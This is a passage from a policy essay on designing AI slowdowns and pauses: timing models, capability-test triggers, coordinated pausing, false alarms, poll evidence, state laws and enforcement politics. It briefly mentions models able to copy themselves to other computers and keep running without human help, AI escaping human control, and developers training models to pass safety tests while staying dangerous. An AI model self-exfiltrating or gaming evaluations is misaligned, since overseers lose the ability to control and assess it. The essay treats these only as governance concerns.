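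A long slowdown also builds up an overhang. As chips and methods improve, more companies and countries can afford to exceed the limit, and each would make a larger jump by doing so. Enforcement becomes harder as the temptation to cheat grows. Raising the limit slowly eases some of this pressure. The alternative is to restrict chip production or the publication of research, and Calero thinks either would be very costly. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 post on "partial pauses", similarly warned that a badly designed one could end in much faster progress and a more intense international race.

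The overhang might be smaller for two reasons. Chipmakers improve their products partly through experience and large-scale production, so a restriction that reduced demand for five years might also slow improvements in chips. A six-month pause would be too short to have this effect. Compute is also scarce now, so other users might want any chips a restriction left idle, although companies could move those chips back to research once the restriction ended. Calero raises both points but says it is hard to be confident about either.

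He also accepts that a complete pause could sometimes be better than a slowdown. If harm appears suddenly at some level of capability, and no earlier sign shows where that level is, even slow progress could take a company past it. A pause also makes more sense if models close to that level are no more useful for research than weaker ones, since there is then little reason to build them. And if preparation takes many years, a slowdown may not give enough time.

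### The case for starting early

According to the argument about critical windows, time near the danger is valuable, but companies would be holding nearly dangerous models during that time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to weigh the safety knowledge gained during a pause against the risk of holding such models. Gan takes the setting from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which there is a 75% chance of catastrophe in the 18 months after AI automates all coding if development continues at full speed.

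In the basic version, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start. If companies move their research compute to safety work during that pause, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%. Later pauses help less, because the current models are more dangerous to keep by then and fewer risky steps are left for the new knowledge to make safer. A pause that starts after about month 17 makes things worse.

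Calero's reasoning holds once Gan changes two assumptions. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the beginning no longer applies by then, the best time to start the pause moves to about month nine. Waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once, which is a small gain next to the added risk of waiting too long.

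It can also be hard to start a pause at the right time. In the same version, Gan adds a very loose limit on risk, equivalent to about a 14% chance of catastrophe a month. Only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 stay within it, which gives the regulator about ten weeks to act. Researchers learn too little about the final models from earlier pauses, and later ones begin after the risk has passed the limit.

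In Gan's model, an overhang can even help. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing during it, because the company has more compute when it resumes and spends less time at the dangerous levels. This result assumes that each advance carries the same risk however quickly the company makes it. If rushing makes an advance riskier, the overhang could do harm. Gan's inputs are judgments rather than measurements, so the exact dates mean little. The model is more useful for showing that the choice of date depends on how dangerous it is to keep the current models and how well today's safety research will apply to later ones.

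"Early" in this model also means after AI has automated software engineering, which is later than some people want to start. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin by roughly the time of that automation, which it defines as the point when companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its team members' median forecasts put this between 2027 and 2030. Some of them think strict limits today would clearly be good on balance, while others think they would make little difference or help slightly. All of them support trying moderate limits immediately.

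The reasons given for starting early are mostly practical. Officials and companies that had already operated a limit would be better at operating a stricter one, and the precedent would make the stricter one easier to introduce. A government that planned to wait might also never impose the limit. It could change its mind, or experts could argue for so long over whether AI had automated software engineering that AI passed more dangerous milestones. The drawback of an early start is that most of the extra time comes before automation and less of it during the more dangerous period afterwards.

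An early pause could make later ones harder to impose. If it harmed companies and people saw no benefit, opponents would be better organised the next time. This is a reason to begin with a trial that tests the procedures without stopping much work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

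### Triggers

A trigger lets lawmakers agree on a restriction before they agree on when to use it. In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, some participants proposed a conditional pause. Developers would keep working until standard tests showed that a model had become dangerous, and would then stop until they could show that the risk was under control. One possible trigger is a model's ability to perform most of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help.

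Supporters of a pause that starts only when a system fails a test for extreme danger argued that researchers would then have powerful models to study during the pause, and that more people would accept it. Nobody would have to give up work already under way, and few people openly defend building a system that has just failed such a test. Critics replied that laws and treaties take years to prepare, so a government that waited for a failed test before starting on the rules would be too late. That objection has much less force if the law is already in place and only the halt depends on a failed test.

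Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out how such a pause could apply to several developers at once. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
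4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, usually with an auditor's help.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models that customers were already using, and would stop publishing research that could help others build them. Alaga and Schuett are less certain whether developers should stop the related research itself. If that research continued, developers could improve their methods on small models and apply them all at once to large ones after the pause, which would create the overhang described above.

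The scheme applies only after a failed test, but it then affects every participant. If OpenAI's Hugging Face breach had counted as a failed test, Anthropic, Google and the other participants would have had to stop work on similar models too. How much work they had to stop would depend on the meaning of "similar", which Alaga and Schuett leave open. It could refer to a model's size, design, training data or compute.

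They describe four ways to run the scheme: public pressure alone, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, or a law. They see the shared auditor as a good compromise between what would be desirable and what companies might accept, and want a legal requirement eventually. They cite a survey from the time in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though agreeing on a particular threshold is much harder.

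A trigger can operate without a new decision by officials. For most of the trading day, for example, US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%. Calero suggests similar circuit-breakers for AI, because it may progress faster than a central body can deliberate. For recursive self-improvement, he would watch several signs together, including how much AI speeds up a company's researchers, what share of its compute it spends on running AI for its own research, and how quickly scores on a capability index are rising. Capability measurements are slower and more open to dispute than a share index, which everyone can see at once.

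He also suggests a schedule that applies unless somebody overrides it. For instance, a government might let a limit on training compute rise by 50% a year, tightening it if AI advanced faster than forecast and loosening it if AI advanced more slowly. Companies could plan around the schedule, and officials would not have to prove an emergency before the limit took effect. The forecast behind the schedule could still be badly wrong.

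The default determines who has to act. If a restriction waits for a trigger, the people who want it must show that the condition has been met, while under a schedule the people who want a change must make the case for it. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium on data centres lasts until Congress acts, so political deadlock would prolong it. A pause with a fixed expiry date would lapse during a deadlock, even if the danger had grown.

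### False alarms and missed ones

Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold for pausing because it is so disruptive, but they also want to avoid missing a dangerous model. These aims conflict whenever tests are imperfect. Suppose companies test 200 models over several years and four are dangerous. A sensitive test might flag all four but also flag 20 harmless models, causing 24 pauses. A less sensitive test might flag two dangerous models and two harmless ones, causing only four pauses but missing the other two dangerous models.

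If each failure stopped all the leading developers for three months, and the pauses did not overlap, the sensitive test would halt them for six years in total and the other test for one year. Most of the six years would be wasted, which would be justified only if missing a dangerous model could be catastrophic.

Responding in stages would make false alarms less disruptive. After a model first failed a test, its developer could isolate it while an independent team repeated the test. Other developers would stop only if the second team confirmed the result. If the retest took two weeks and cleared most of the harmless models, most false alarms would delay one model by two weeks rather than the whole frontier by three months. The delay would be dangerous only if other developers could reach the same capability within those two weeks, so the stages would have to become shorter as AI research accelerated.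 A government could tighten limits on research compute in similar stages as warning signs accumulated.

Repeated false alarms may also make people take the next warning less seriously, a worry that Alaga and Schuett raise. They note that the open letter of March 2023 had already provoked some scepticism because it seemed to warn of dangers that existing models did not pose. An unnecessary pause would be more expensive than an unnecessary letter and might do more damage to the credibility of later warnings.

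Companies could also cause false alarms on purpose. A leading developer might trigger a pause to delay its competitors, and a lagging one might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent testing and whistleblower protection, since the deception would probably involve several teams. Developers are also tempted to avoid a pause by training a model to pass the tests even though it remains dangerous.

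### Who ends a restriction, and on what evidence

Whoever benefits most from ending a restriction is usually a poor judge of when it should end. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when their 2026 pauses could stop. Letting developers decide would cause another problem in a coordinated pause, because those whose own models had not failed would probably want to restart before the one whose model had. Alaga and Schuett discuss having developers vote, which could break competition law, or having an auditor or regulator decide. In their legally binding version of a coordinated pause, the auditor makes a recommendation and the regulator decides.

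They suggest that restarting work might need stronger evidence than continuing it would have. A model that had failed one set of tests would have to pass a harder and more varied set. This would keep a developer from making small changes until the model just passed the original test, and would prevent work from stopping and starting repeatedly around a single score. It would also prolong pauses caused by false alarms. They doubt that anyone can reduce the decision to a formula, so whoever makes it will need some discretion.

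The evidence required to end a restriction should match the reason for imposing it. If a government stopped work because a model could help to make biological weapons, it could look for safeguards that withstood expert attempts to get around them. If it acted to gain time for alignment research, it would need evidence that the research had made the next models safer, which is much harder to obtain. Calero would end a slowdown when further preparation no longer reduced the risk much. A new critical window might then open at a higher level of capability and require another slowdown. If windows kept appearing, the pace of development would be permanently limited.

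Ending a restriction suddenly releases the whole overhang at once. A government could avoid this by raising the limit gradually. Calero mentions another possibility, which is to keep a slowly rising limit on training runs until it reaches the size at which physical constraints, such as delays in moving data between chips, make larger runs impractical, so that the limit no longer holds anything back.

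International agreements may end before anyone wants them to. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers two countries that pause while their chip stocks keep growing. The later one of them secretly resumed work, the more compute it would have and the faster it could reach the frozen frontier, leaving the other less time to notice and respond. In his example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six months two years later.

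Monitoring can make cheating unattractive, but it has to become more intensive as this time shrinks. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If it were half as expensive, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it were twice as expensive, the agreement would not be worth making. Gan stresses that these figures are illustrative. They still suggest that a long pause needs either some control over the growth of compute or monitoring that becomes cheaper over time. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040.

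Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview about Plan A, report that the pause may continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment. Some people regard this as a necessary safeguard and others as the main danger. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from the 2023 debate, argued that there was a considerable chance that society would impose an indefinite ban in practice, whatever the original supporters of a pause intended.

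### Would the rules have to cover more and more people?

The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in September 2026. He thinks the word "pause" is misleading because researchers have little reason to expect a dramatic improvement in controlling AI soon. A restriction that lasts as long as regulators remain concerned could last a very long time, and it would have to cover more and more people as it went on.

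His argument rests on his estimate that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year over the past four years, with a range from threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years and $1,000 in six. A rule that prohibited a fixed level of capability might cover a few companies at first, then thousands, and eventually anyone with an ordinary computer. Regulators would have to monitor more kinds of hardware, and perhaps most software too, because no clear line separates AI from other software.

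The speed of this expansion depends heavily on the estimate. At the threefold rate, the same work would still cost about $37 million after three years and $1.4 million after six. Hanson's figure also covers the cost of getting answers from a model, not the cost of training one that can give them. If a restriction prevented anyone from building a large model, nobody could distil cheaper ones from it, and the cost of its abilities would probably fall more slowly. But better chips and methods also make training cheaper, so the problem would still arise, only later.

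Governments could try to avoid the problem by limiting only the leading companies. The threshold would rise with the frontier, and the rules would stop covering older capabilities as they became common. Hanson thinks this might make sense if the only worry is that the most powerful systems will escape human control, since more powerful systems might restrain weaker ones. But he expects strict limits on the leaders to let others catch up, and the rules would then have to cover them too.

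His reply depends on how strict the limits are. On the index that rises by 15 points a year, if the nearest unrestricted developer starts 15 points behind, it catches up in one year when the leaders stop completely, in 18 months when they slow to five points a year, and in five years when they slow to 12. The real times could be longer, because followers would have less to copy. A waiting period that delays each of the leaders' models by a few weeks could therefore cover only those companies for years, while a long halt would soon have to cover more companies or stop working.

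Whether a rule for the leaders is enough also depends on the danger. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models exist, even if some of them can help with defence. A rule that moved with the frontier would eventually let everyone have that capability. Hanson's objection is strong for dangers of this kind, because a government would have to keep widening the rule or use the time gained to build other defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

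Hanson adds that people mostly learn to control things by observing and handling examples of them, so researchers would learn little about controlling powerful AI if it were kept from existing. This is a stronger argument against a long halt at capabilities far below the dangerous level than against a slowdown inside the critical window, when researchers would have suitable models to study. Lawmakers could also limit in advance how a restriction spreads to more developers. A restriction on the leading companies might expire when an unrestricted developer came within six months of them, unless the legislature voted to extend it to that developer.

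## Does precision cost political support?

A clause that ended a restriction once an unrestricted developer came within six months of the leaders would spare many smaller companies. It would also give legislators another provision to debate, and someone would have to measure how far behind the leaders that developer was. Most attempts to make a restriction more precise likewise protect bystanders but add a definition that opponents can dispute and officials have to apply.

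A legislature or an executive has to enact a restriction, and if it is to bind rival states, their governments have to agree to it. Officials then have to enforce it, and it has to survive elections, lawsuits and lobbying by everyone who loses money because of it. Precision might make one of these steps easier and another harder.

### Enactment

A campaign depends on volunteers, small donors and people who telephone their representatives, and it recruits them more easily with a demand they can repeat to a neighbour. "Build no more AI data centres" is such a demand. The AI Futures Project's rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research is longer, and its supporters would first have to explain why anyone uses AI to do AI research.

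A broad measure can also unite people who fear different things. In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. A limit on recursive self-improvement would appeal mainly to people worried about extinction. A halt to data centres offers something to people with any of these worries, and to people who just want lower electricity bills.

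But a broad measure also creates more opponents. If data centres are halted, builders, landowners, electricity companies, chipmakers and the towns that collect the taxes lose money, as do AI developers. Apart from the developers, none of these groups would lose money directly from a waiting period before a company uses its newest model in research. Hospitals and banks that buy AI services would also have little reason to lobby against a waiting period.

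The few companies that a narrow rule affects will still care about it a great deal. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a rule depends on who bears its costs and who gets its benefits. If a handful of companies bear the costs and the benefits are spread across the public, the companies have a strong reason to fight the rule, while hardly anyone else has a reason to campaign for it. Narrow limits on frontier AI fit this description well. Wilson thought such rules usually needed a skilled advocate who could mobilise the public, often with the help of a scandal.

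They differ from his typical case because some of the companies that would bear the burden want a rule, provided that it also binds their competitors. Amodei has asked for a waiting period. He seems much less likely to ask for a moratorium on data centres, since Anthropic needs them. A narrow measure can therefore divide the industry, whereas a broad one gives all companies the same reason to object.

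A narrow measure may also need less public enthusiasm. In *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (2021), Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued that the US Congress passes a good deal of bipartisan legislation on subjects that few voters follow. When a subject becomes prominent, each party has more reason to deny the other a victory. A technical provision on waiting periods could pass quietly inside a large defence bill. A mass campaign for a pause would put far more pressure on Congress, but it might also make AI a partisan issue.

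Concern about AI has not fully split along party lines yet. A researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center concluded from a survey in early 2026 that the concern was bipartisan, and that either party could gain by persuading the public that it had the right approach.

### What voters say they want

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a similar share, 64%, in an Associated Press-NORC survey published in October. The surveys offered slightly different answer options, so a small difference between them means little, but there is no sign that the Hugging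 Face breach in July caused a surge of alarm.

People who want AI to slow down don't necessarily support a particular restriction, and poll answers about restrictions depend heavily on the wording. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place". The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and gave no reason to oppose it. Of the 1,509 adults who answered, 67% were in favour and 16% against.

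A CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters in October 2026 did give respondents a reason to oppose a pause. According to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*, 52% wanted advanced AI paused until Congress adopts safety rules, and 32% wanted development to continue so that the United States does not fall behind China. The lead for a pause was 20 points, compared with 51 in the Verasight poll. The polls were more than a year apart and had different samples, so the mention of China may not explain the whole drop. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 27% preferred a pause and nearly 55% preferred to let companies continue while Congress prepares rules.

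Voters also tend to prefer milder measures when given the choice. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions, found that nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, while just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe.

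The most informative comparison comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies. The "standards" option would have required companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. The "ban" option would have prohibited building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The table leaves out respondents who were unsure.

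| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% to 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| No local data centre, or one with no AI rules | 57% to 21% |
| A local data centre with AI safeguards, or none | 47% to 38% |

A ban easily beats doing nothing, but it loses two-thirds of its supporters when standards are also an option. Much of the apparent support for a ban therefore seems to be a wish for the government to do something. A campaign for a broad measure could poll very well until its opponents proposed a moderate alternative.

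The survey has weaknesses. The institute that ran it favours AI regulation and recruited people from online panels that anyone can join. Respondents also contradicted themselves. Only 21% preferred the ban to standards, but 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which is close to the ban. People often agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't shown an alternative, so the forced choices are probably the better guide.

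Even these choices are not between a precise slowdown and a blunt one, because the standards in the survey would regulate how companies build advanced AI without necessarily delaying it. None of these polls included a choice between a 90-day waiting period and a halt to all large training runs, and many voters would probably have no opinion about the waiting period.

Opposition to data centres shows that a broad measure can have plenty of support and still divide people by party. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), 82% of Georgia's Democrats and 61% of its Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, a gap of 21 points. When it came to building more data centres for AI, 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were opposed, a gap of 32 points. Both gaps come from the same 1,000 likely voters, so differences between samples cannot explain why the second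 is wider. The voters who objected to data centres mentioned the environment, nearby quality of life, and water and electricity use, rather than dangerous AI.

Opposition to data centres is also growing much faster than worry about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since February and March, while broader opinions of AI stayed about the same.

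Large majorities in polls do not guarantee that Congress will pass a law. In April 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* found that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred safeguards on AI, while 6% preferred no regulation, yet Congress passed no such law before the November elections. Polls like these suggest that politicians will rarely lose votes for voting for AI rules, but they do not show that politicians will lose votes for ignoring the subject.

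### What the states have passed

The nearest thing to a test of whether narrower bills do better comes from California. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After obtaining amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

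Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected largely to its imprecision. He wrote that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He thought the bill was both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, in the terms of Schauer's analysis of rules.

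Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not ban the release of a dangerous model, or require a shutdown mechanism or an outside audit. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

New York followed a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators had agreed to drop that prohibition and rewrite much of the text to resemble California's new law. Illinois has since passed a law that is also narrower than SB 1047.

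These bills are good evidence that milder rules are easier to enact, but weak evidence that more precise ones are. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, so it identifies frontier models in much the same way that Newsom had criticised. The strength of the duties changed most. The laws that passed mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing, while the bills that failed or were changed would have let a state forbid a release.

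Other things had changed in California too. After the veto, Newsom had appointed a group of experts to advise him, and lawmakers had another year to get used to the subject. More importantly, these are transparency laws, and none of them slows AI development. A narrow slowdown would cost the leading companies much more than publishing a safety framework does, so they would probably fight it harder.

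### The Texas pause

In August 2026 Texas, a Republican state that usually welcomes new industry, paused grid approvals for data centres, though not out of concern about dangerous AI systems. The pause was far blunter than anything California had considered. New York also paused permits for large data centres.

The Texas pause is good evidence that a broad measure can be politically possible, even under leaders who like the industry it restricts. People who live near a data centre can object to it without believing any forecast about future AI, because they can see the building and imagine its effect on their electricity supply.

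The same facts make the pause an unreliable way to reduce AI risk. A government that stops construction to protect its grid will let it resume once the grid can cope. Trump has said developers should supply their own electricity and compensate communities, according to UA.News. If companies did both, they would remove much of the reason for the pause, but the models they trained in the data centers would be as dangerous as before. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that companies can weaken support for statewide moratoriums by promising to pay the related electricity costs and reduce the local environmental impact.

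Campaigners who join a coalition like this keep their allies only as long as the allies' own problems last. A residents' group that gets a new substation and lower bills has no reason to keep demanding a halt that lasts until researchers solve alignment.

### Agreement between rivals

A simple rule seems easier for rival states to negotiate because it has fewer terms to settle. To agree on a halt, two governments have to decide which activities to prohibit, when the halt starts and how it can end. For a waiting period, they also have to decide what counts as a new model, what counts as AI research, whether safety work is exempt and who may extend the wait. On each of these extra points, one side could seek an advantage or suspect the other of doing so.

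But a halt also requires much larger concessions. If the United States is several months ahead of China when both stop, the agreement keeps China behind for as long as it lasts. Chinese negotiators could reasonably demand something in return, such as access to chips, and the agreement would then no longer be simple. A joint ban on AI systems that help people make biological weapons would not lock in either country's lead, which supports Amodei's view that such a ban would be the easiest agreement to reach.

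Arms control shows that where a treaty draws the line can matter more than how much it covers. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests. They failed largely because they could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake at a distance. In 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. That summer the three governments were able to agree on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because each side could detect those tests from far away. The treaty left underground tests alone, and both superpowers continued them for decades.

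The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. This breadth was deliberate, because inspectors could not easily tell from outside which kind of warhead a missile carried, and looking for banned missiles is simpler than counting permitted ones. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019. The main reason it gave was a Russian violation, but American officials also complained that the treaty prevented them from matching China's missiles. Many of those were conventional, so the breadth that had made inspection easier also gave the United States a reason to leave.

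Negotiators face the same problem with AI computing as with the missile warheads. From outside, a data centre answering customers' questions looks much like one training a model, whereas one that has shut down can be recognised by its very low power use. The AI Futures Project therefore expects an unprepared international agreement to be blunter than an unprepared domestic rule. A government could tell its own companies to spend all their compute on customers and send inspectors to check, but two rivals with no agreed way of checking might each have to switch off most of their AI chips for a time.

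That would be extremely expensive, and neither government could easily accept it outside an emergency. So rivals can verify broad measures more easily but would find narrow ones easier to accept. A measure that is both narrow and easy to observe would avoid this trade-off, as the treaty on atmospheric nuclear tests did, but much of the work that makes AI more capable is hard to observe, as underground tests were.

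### Enforcement and discretion

Within one country, a blunt rule is easier to enforce because officials make fewer judgments. If a company may spend no compute on developing models, any such work is a violation. The AI Futures Project suggests that employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to check how companies divide their compute, if the penalties were harsh. An employee can recognise a forbidden training run much more easily than a dishonest estimate of catastrophic risk.

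The risk ceiling, the most precise of the group's proposals, depends on such estimates, and the AI Futures Project concedes that this makes it the most vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials. Companies would press assessors to find their systems safe, and a government could press them to find a company it disliked unsafe. Bias would be hard to prove because the assessments are a matter of judgment. A company could also bribe officials to ignore a breach of a compute limit, but investigators could check the records of chip use against the limit.

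Voters may want the government to make such decisions but distrust the people who currently run it. In the June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. But 67% of adults in the Associated Press-NORC survey disapproved of Trump's performance on AI, the Los Angeles Times reports. If a narrow rule gave broad powers to an agency under the president, many voters would therefore have to trust an administration whose record on AI they dislike. Trump's critics might fear that he would use those powers against companies that opposed him, and Republicans would have the same worry about a Democratic successor.

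A government could still use a compute rule to punish one company, despite the AI Futures Project's claim that it could not. Suppose company A already uses 65% of its compute for customers and company B only 20%. A rule requiring 70% for customers would make A reduce its other work from 35% of its compute to 30%, a cut of one-seventh. B would have to go from 80% to 30%, a cut of more than three-fifths. An official who wanted to hurt B could choose the 70% figure for that reason and still apply the same rule to every company.

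Blunt rules also tend to acquire exceptions. If large training runs were halted, a weather service, a drug company and the army would soon ask for exemptions, and whoever decided which to grant would have the discretion that lawmakers had kept out of the rule. For example, during Trump's first term the American government imposed tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods and then let importers apply for exemptions. Veljko Fotak and colleagues, in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, found that companies that donated more to Republican politicians were more likely to receive an exemption, and companies that donated more to Democrats were less likely to.

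A broad measure stays fairer than a narrow one only if the government refuses nearly all exceptions, and refusing them gets harder the more harmless work the measure stops. Narrow rules require officials to use discretion from the first day, but broad rules also require more of it over time, often before anyone has designed a fair procedure for using it.

### Do narrow rules protect the leading companies?

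Many critics suspect that narrow AI rules would suit the companies that help write them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and harming start-ups in the process. Aidan Gomez similarly objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful laboratories set the limits for everybody.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, such as by keeping out new competitors. Bruce Yandle (1983) called the typical alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South wanted liquor stores closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly benefited because they could sell more alcohol. On this view, sincere worries about AI could give leading companies respectable cover for rules that protect their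 position.

Rules that impose a fixed cost can have this effect. An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. The small company may give up frontier work or sell itself to the large one. Licences are worse, because an established company can hire people who know how to get them, and it may have helped design the licensing test.

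Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers from the heavier duties, as California did. A rule that slows only the leading companies also lets their competitors catch up. A leading company that wanted protection from competitors would do better to ask for a cap on every company's research compute, or for a halt that began while it was ahead, than for a cap on its own research compute alone.

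A broad measure can protect the leading companies as well as a narrow one can. Under a moratorium on new data centres, Google and OpenAI would keep the ones they have already built, but a new competitor could not build any. It would have to rent from existing owners, who could charge more. Critics who worry about entrenchment therefore have as much reason to object to this broad measure as to a waiting period for frontier companies.

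When companies influence a rule, they may more often weaken it than turn it into a barrier to competitors. The industry draft that Anthropic backed in October 2026 would have let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. That power would rarely affect any company, large or small. But it would still let companies say the law already covered the problem, which could make a stronger law harder to pass.

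Judging a proposal by its supporters is unreliable. A better test is how much it would have required the company that helped draft it to change over the past year. If the company would have had to change almost nothing, the rule may do little for safety, regardless of its effect on competitors.

### Staying in force

A slowdown has to last long enough to be useful, but its benefits are hard to see because, if it works, the harm it was meant to prevent doesn't happen. The disruption continues every month, so the number of people it affects matters more as time passes. A broad restriction raises the price of AI services, delays projects and leaves expensive chips idle. Its opponents can point to a factory that nobody built or a medical model that nobody trained. A narrow restriction on research lets customers keep using existing models and companies keep selling them.

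Public support for the broad measures is also untested. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), the Republican pollster Daron Shaw called opposition to data centres "a short-term win" and described attitudes towards AI regulation as fluid. Most of the people who told pollsters they wanted a pause had not lived with one. After a year without the disaster they had expected, some might like the pause more, while others would decide that the danger had never been real.

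Blunt measures can still last a long time. Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel and did not repeal it until 1995, although the fuel crisis had ended years earlier and many drivers ignored the limit. Once a rule is law, its supporters only need to block its repeal, which is usually easier than passing a new law. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium, if enacted, would have the same protection.

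Narrow rules are more likely to weaken unnoticed. A government can leave the auditors' posts vacant, accept a generous definition of an "old" model or raise a threshold tenfold in a technical update. Few voters would hear about these changes and fewer would understand them, though the companies would understand them fully. Obscurity helps a narrow measure pass without a public fight, but it also leaves the measure with few defenders afterwards.

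A narrow slowdown is probably more likely than a broad one to survive for years, because fewer people have a reason to attack it. That advantage depends on somebody outside the companies and the government paying attention. Published audit results and a duty to explain every change of threshold would help, since a newspaper or a rival company could then notice when the rule had stopped working.

### What a crisis would change

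Precision reduces political support most at the enforcement stage, where narrow rules need experts and trust that governments mostly lack. Between rivals, the loss depends on whether both can observe what the rule limits. Precision generally helps a restriction last. Its effect on enactment is the least settled of the four tests, because simple demands attract both more supporters and more opponents, and the state laws that have passed are mild disclosure rules rather than precise slowdowns.

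A serious AI disaster would probably change enactment the most. Voters would want quick and visible action, and businesses that would normally oppose a broad halt might not dare to do so. A narrow rule could look like an excuse for doing too little. The other tests would change less. Inspectors would be no better at recognising dangerous research than before, and the losses from a broad halt would still begin to accumulate as soon as it started. Rival governments might accept more intrusive checks, or might blame each other and accept none.

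An example with invented figures shows how a crisis could reverse the ranking of narrow and broad measures. Suppose that in normal times a narrow measure has a 50% chance of being enacted, a 50% chance of then being enforced effectively, and an 80% chance of then lasting as long as necessary, for a 20% overall chance of success. A broad measure with chances of 20%, 90% and 40% at the same steps has about a 7% chance. If a crisis raises the chance of enactment to 60% for the narrow measure and 80% for the broad one, the broad measure becomes more likely to succeed, at about 29% against 24%. But suppose officials had already trained inspectors and tested their methods, raising the narrow measure's chance of effective enforcement from 50% to 80%. Its overall chance in the crisis would then be about 38%, higher than the broad measure's.

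## Designing restrictions before a crisis or during one

Having trained inspectors reversed the ranking in that example because a government in a crisis has little time to create anything new and must rely on the people, powers and draft laws it already has. Research on lawmaking after disasters mostly supports this assumption, though it also shows that a measure that is ready to use can still be a poor one.

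### What governments adopt after a shock

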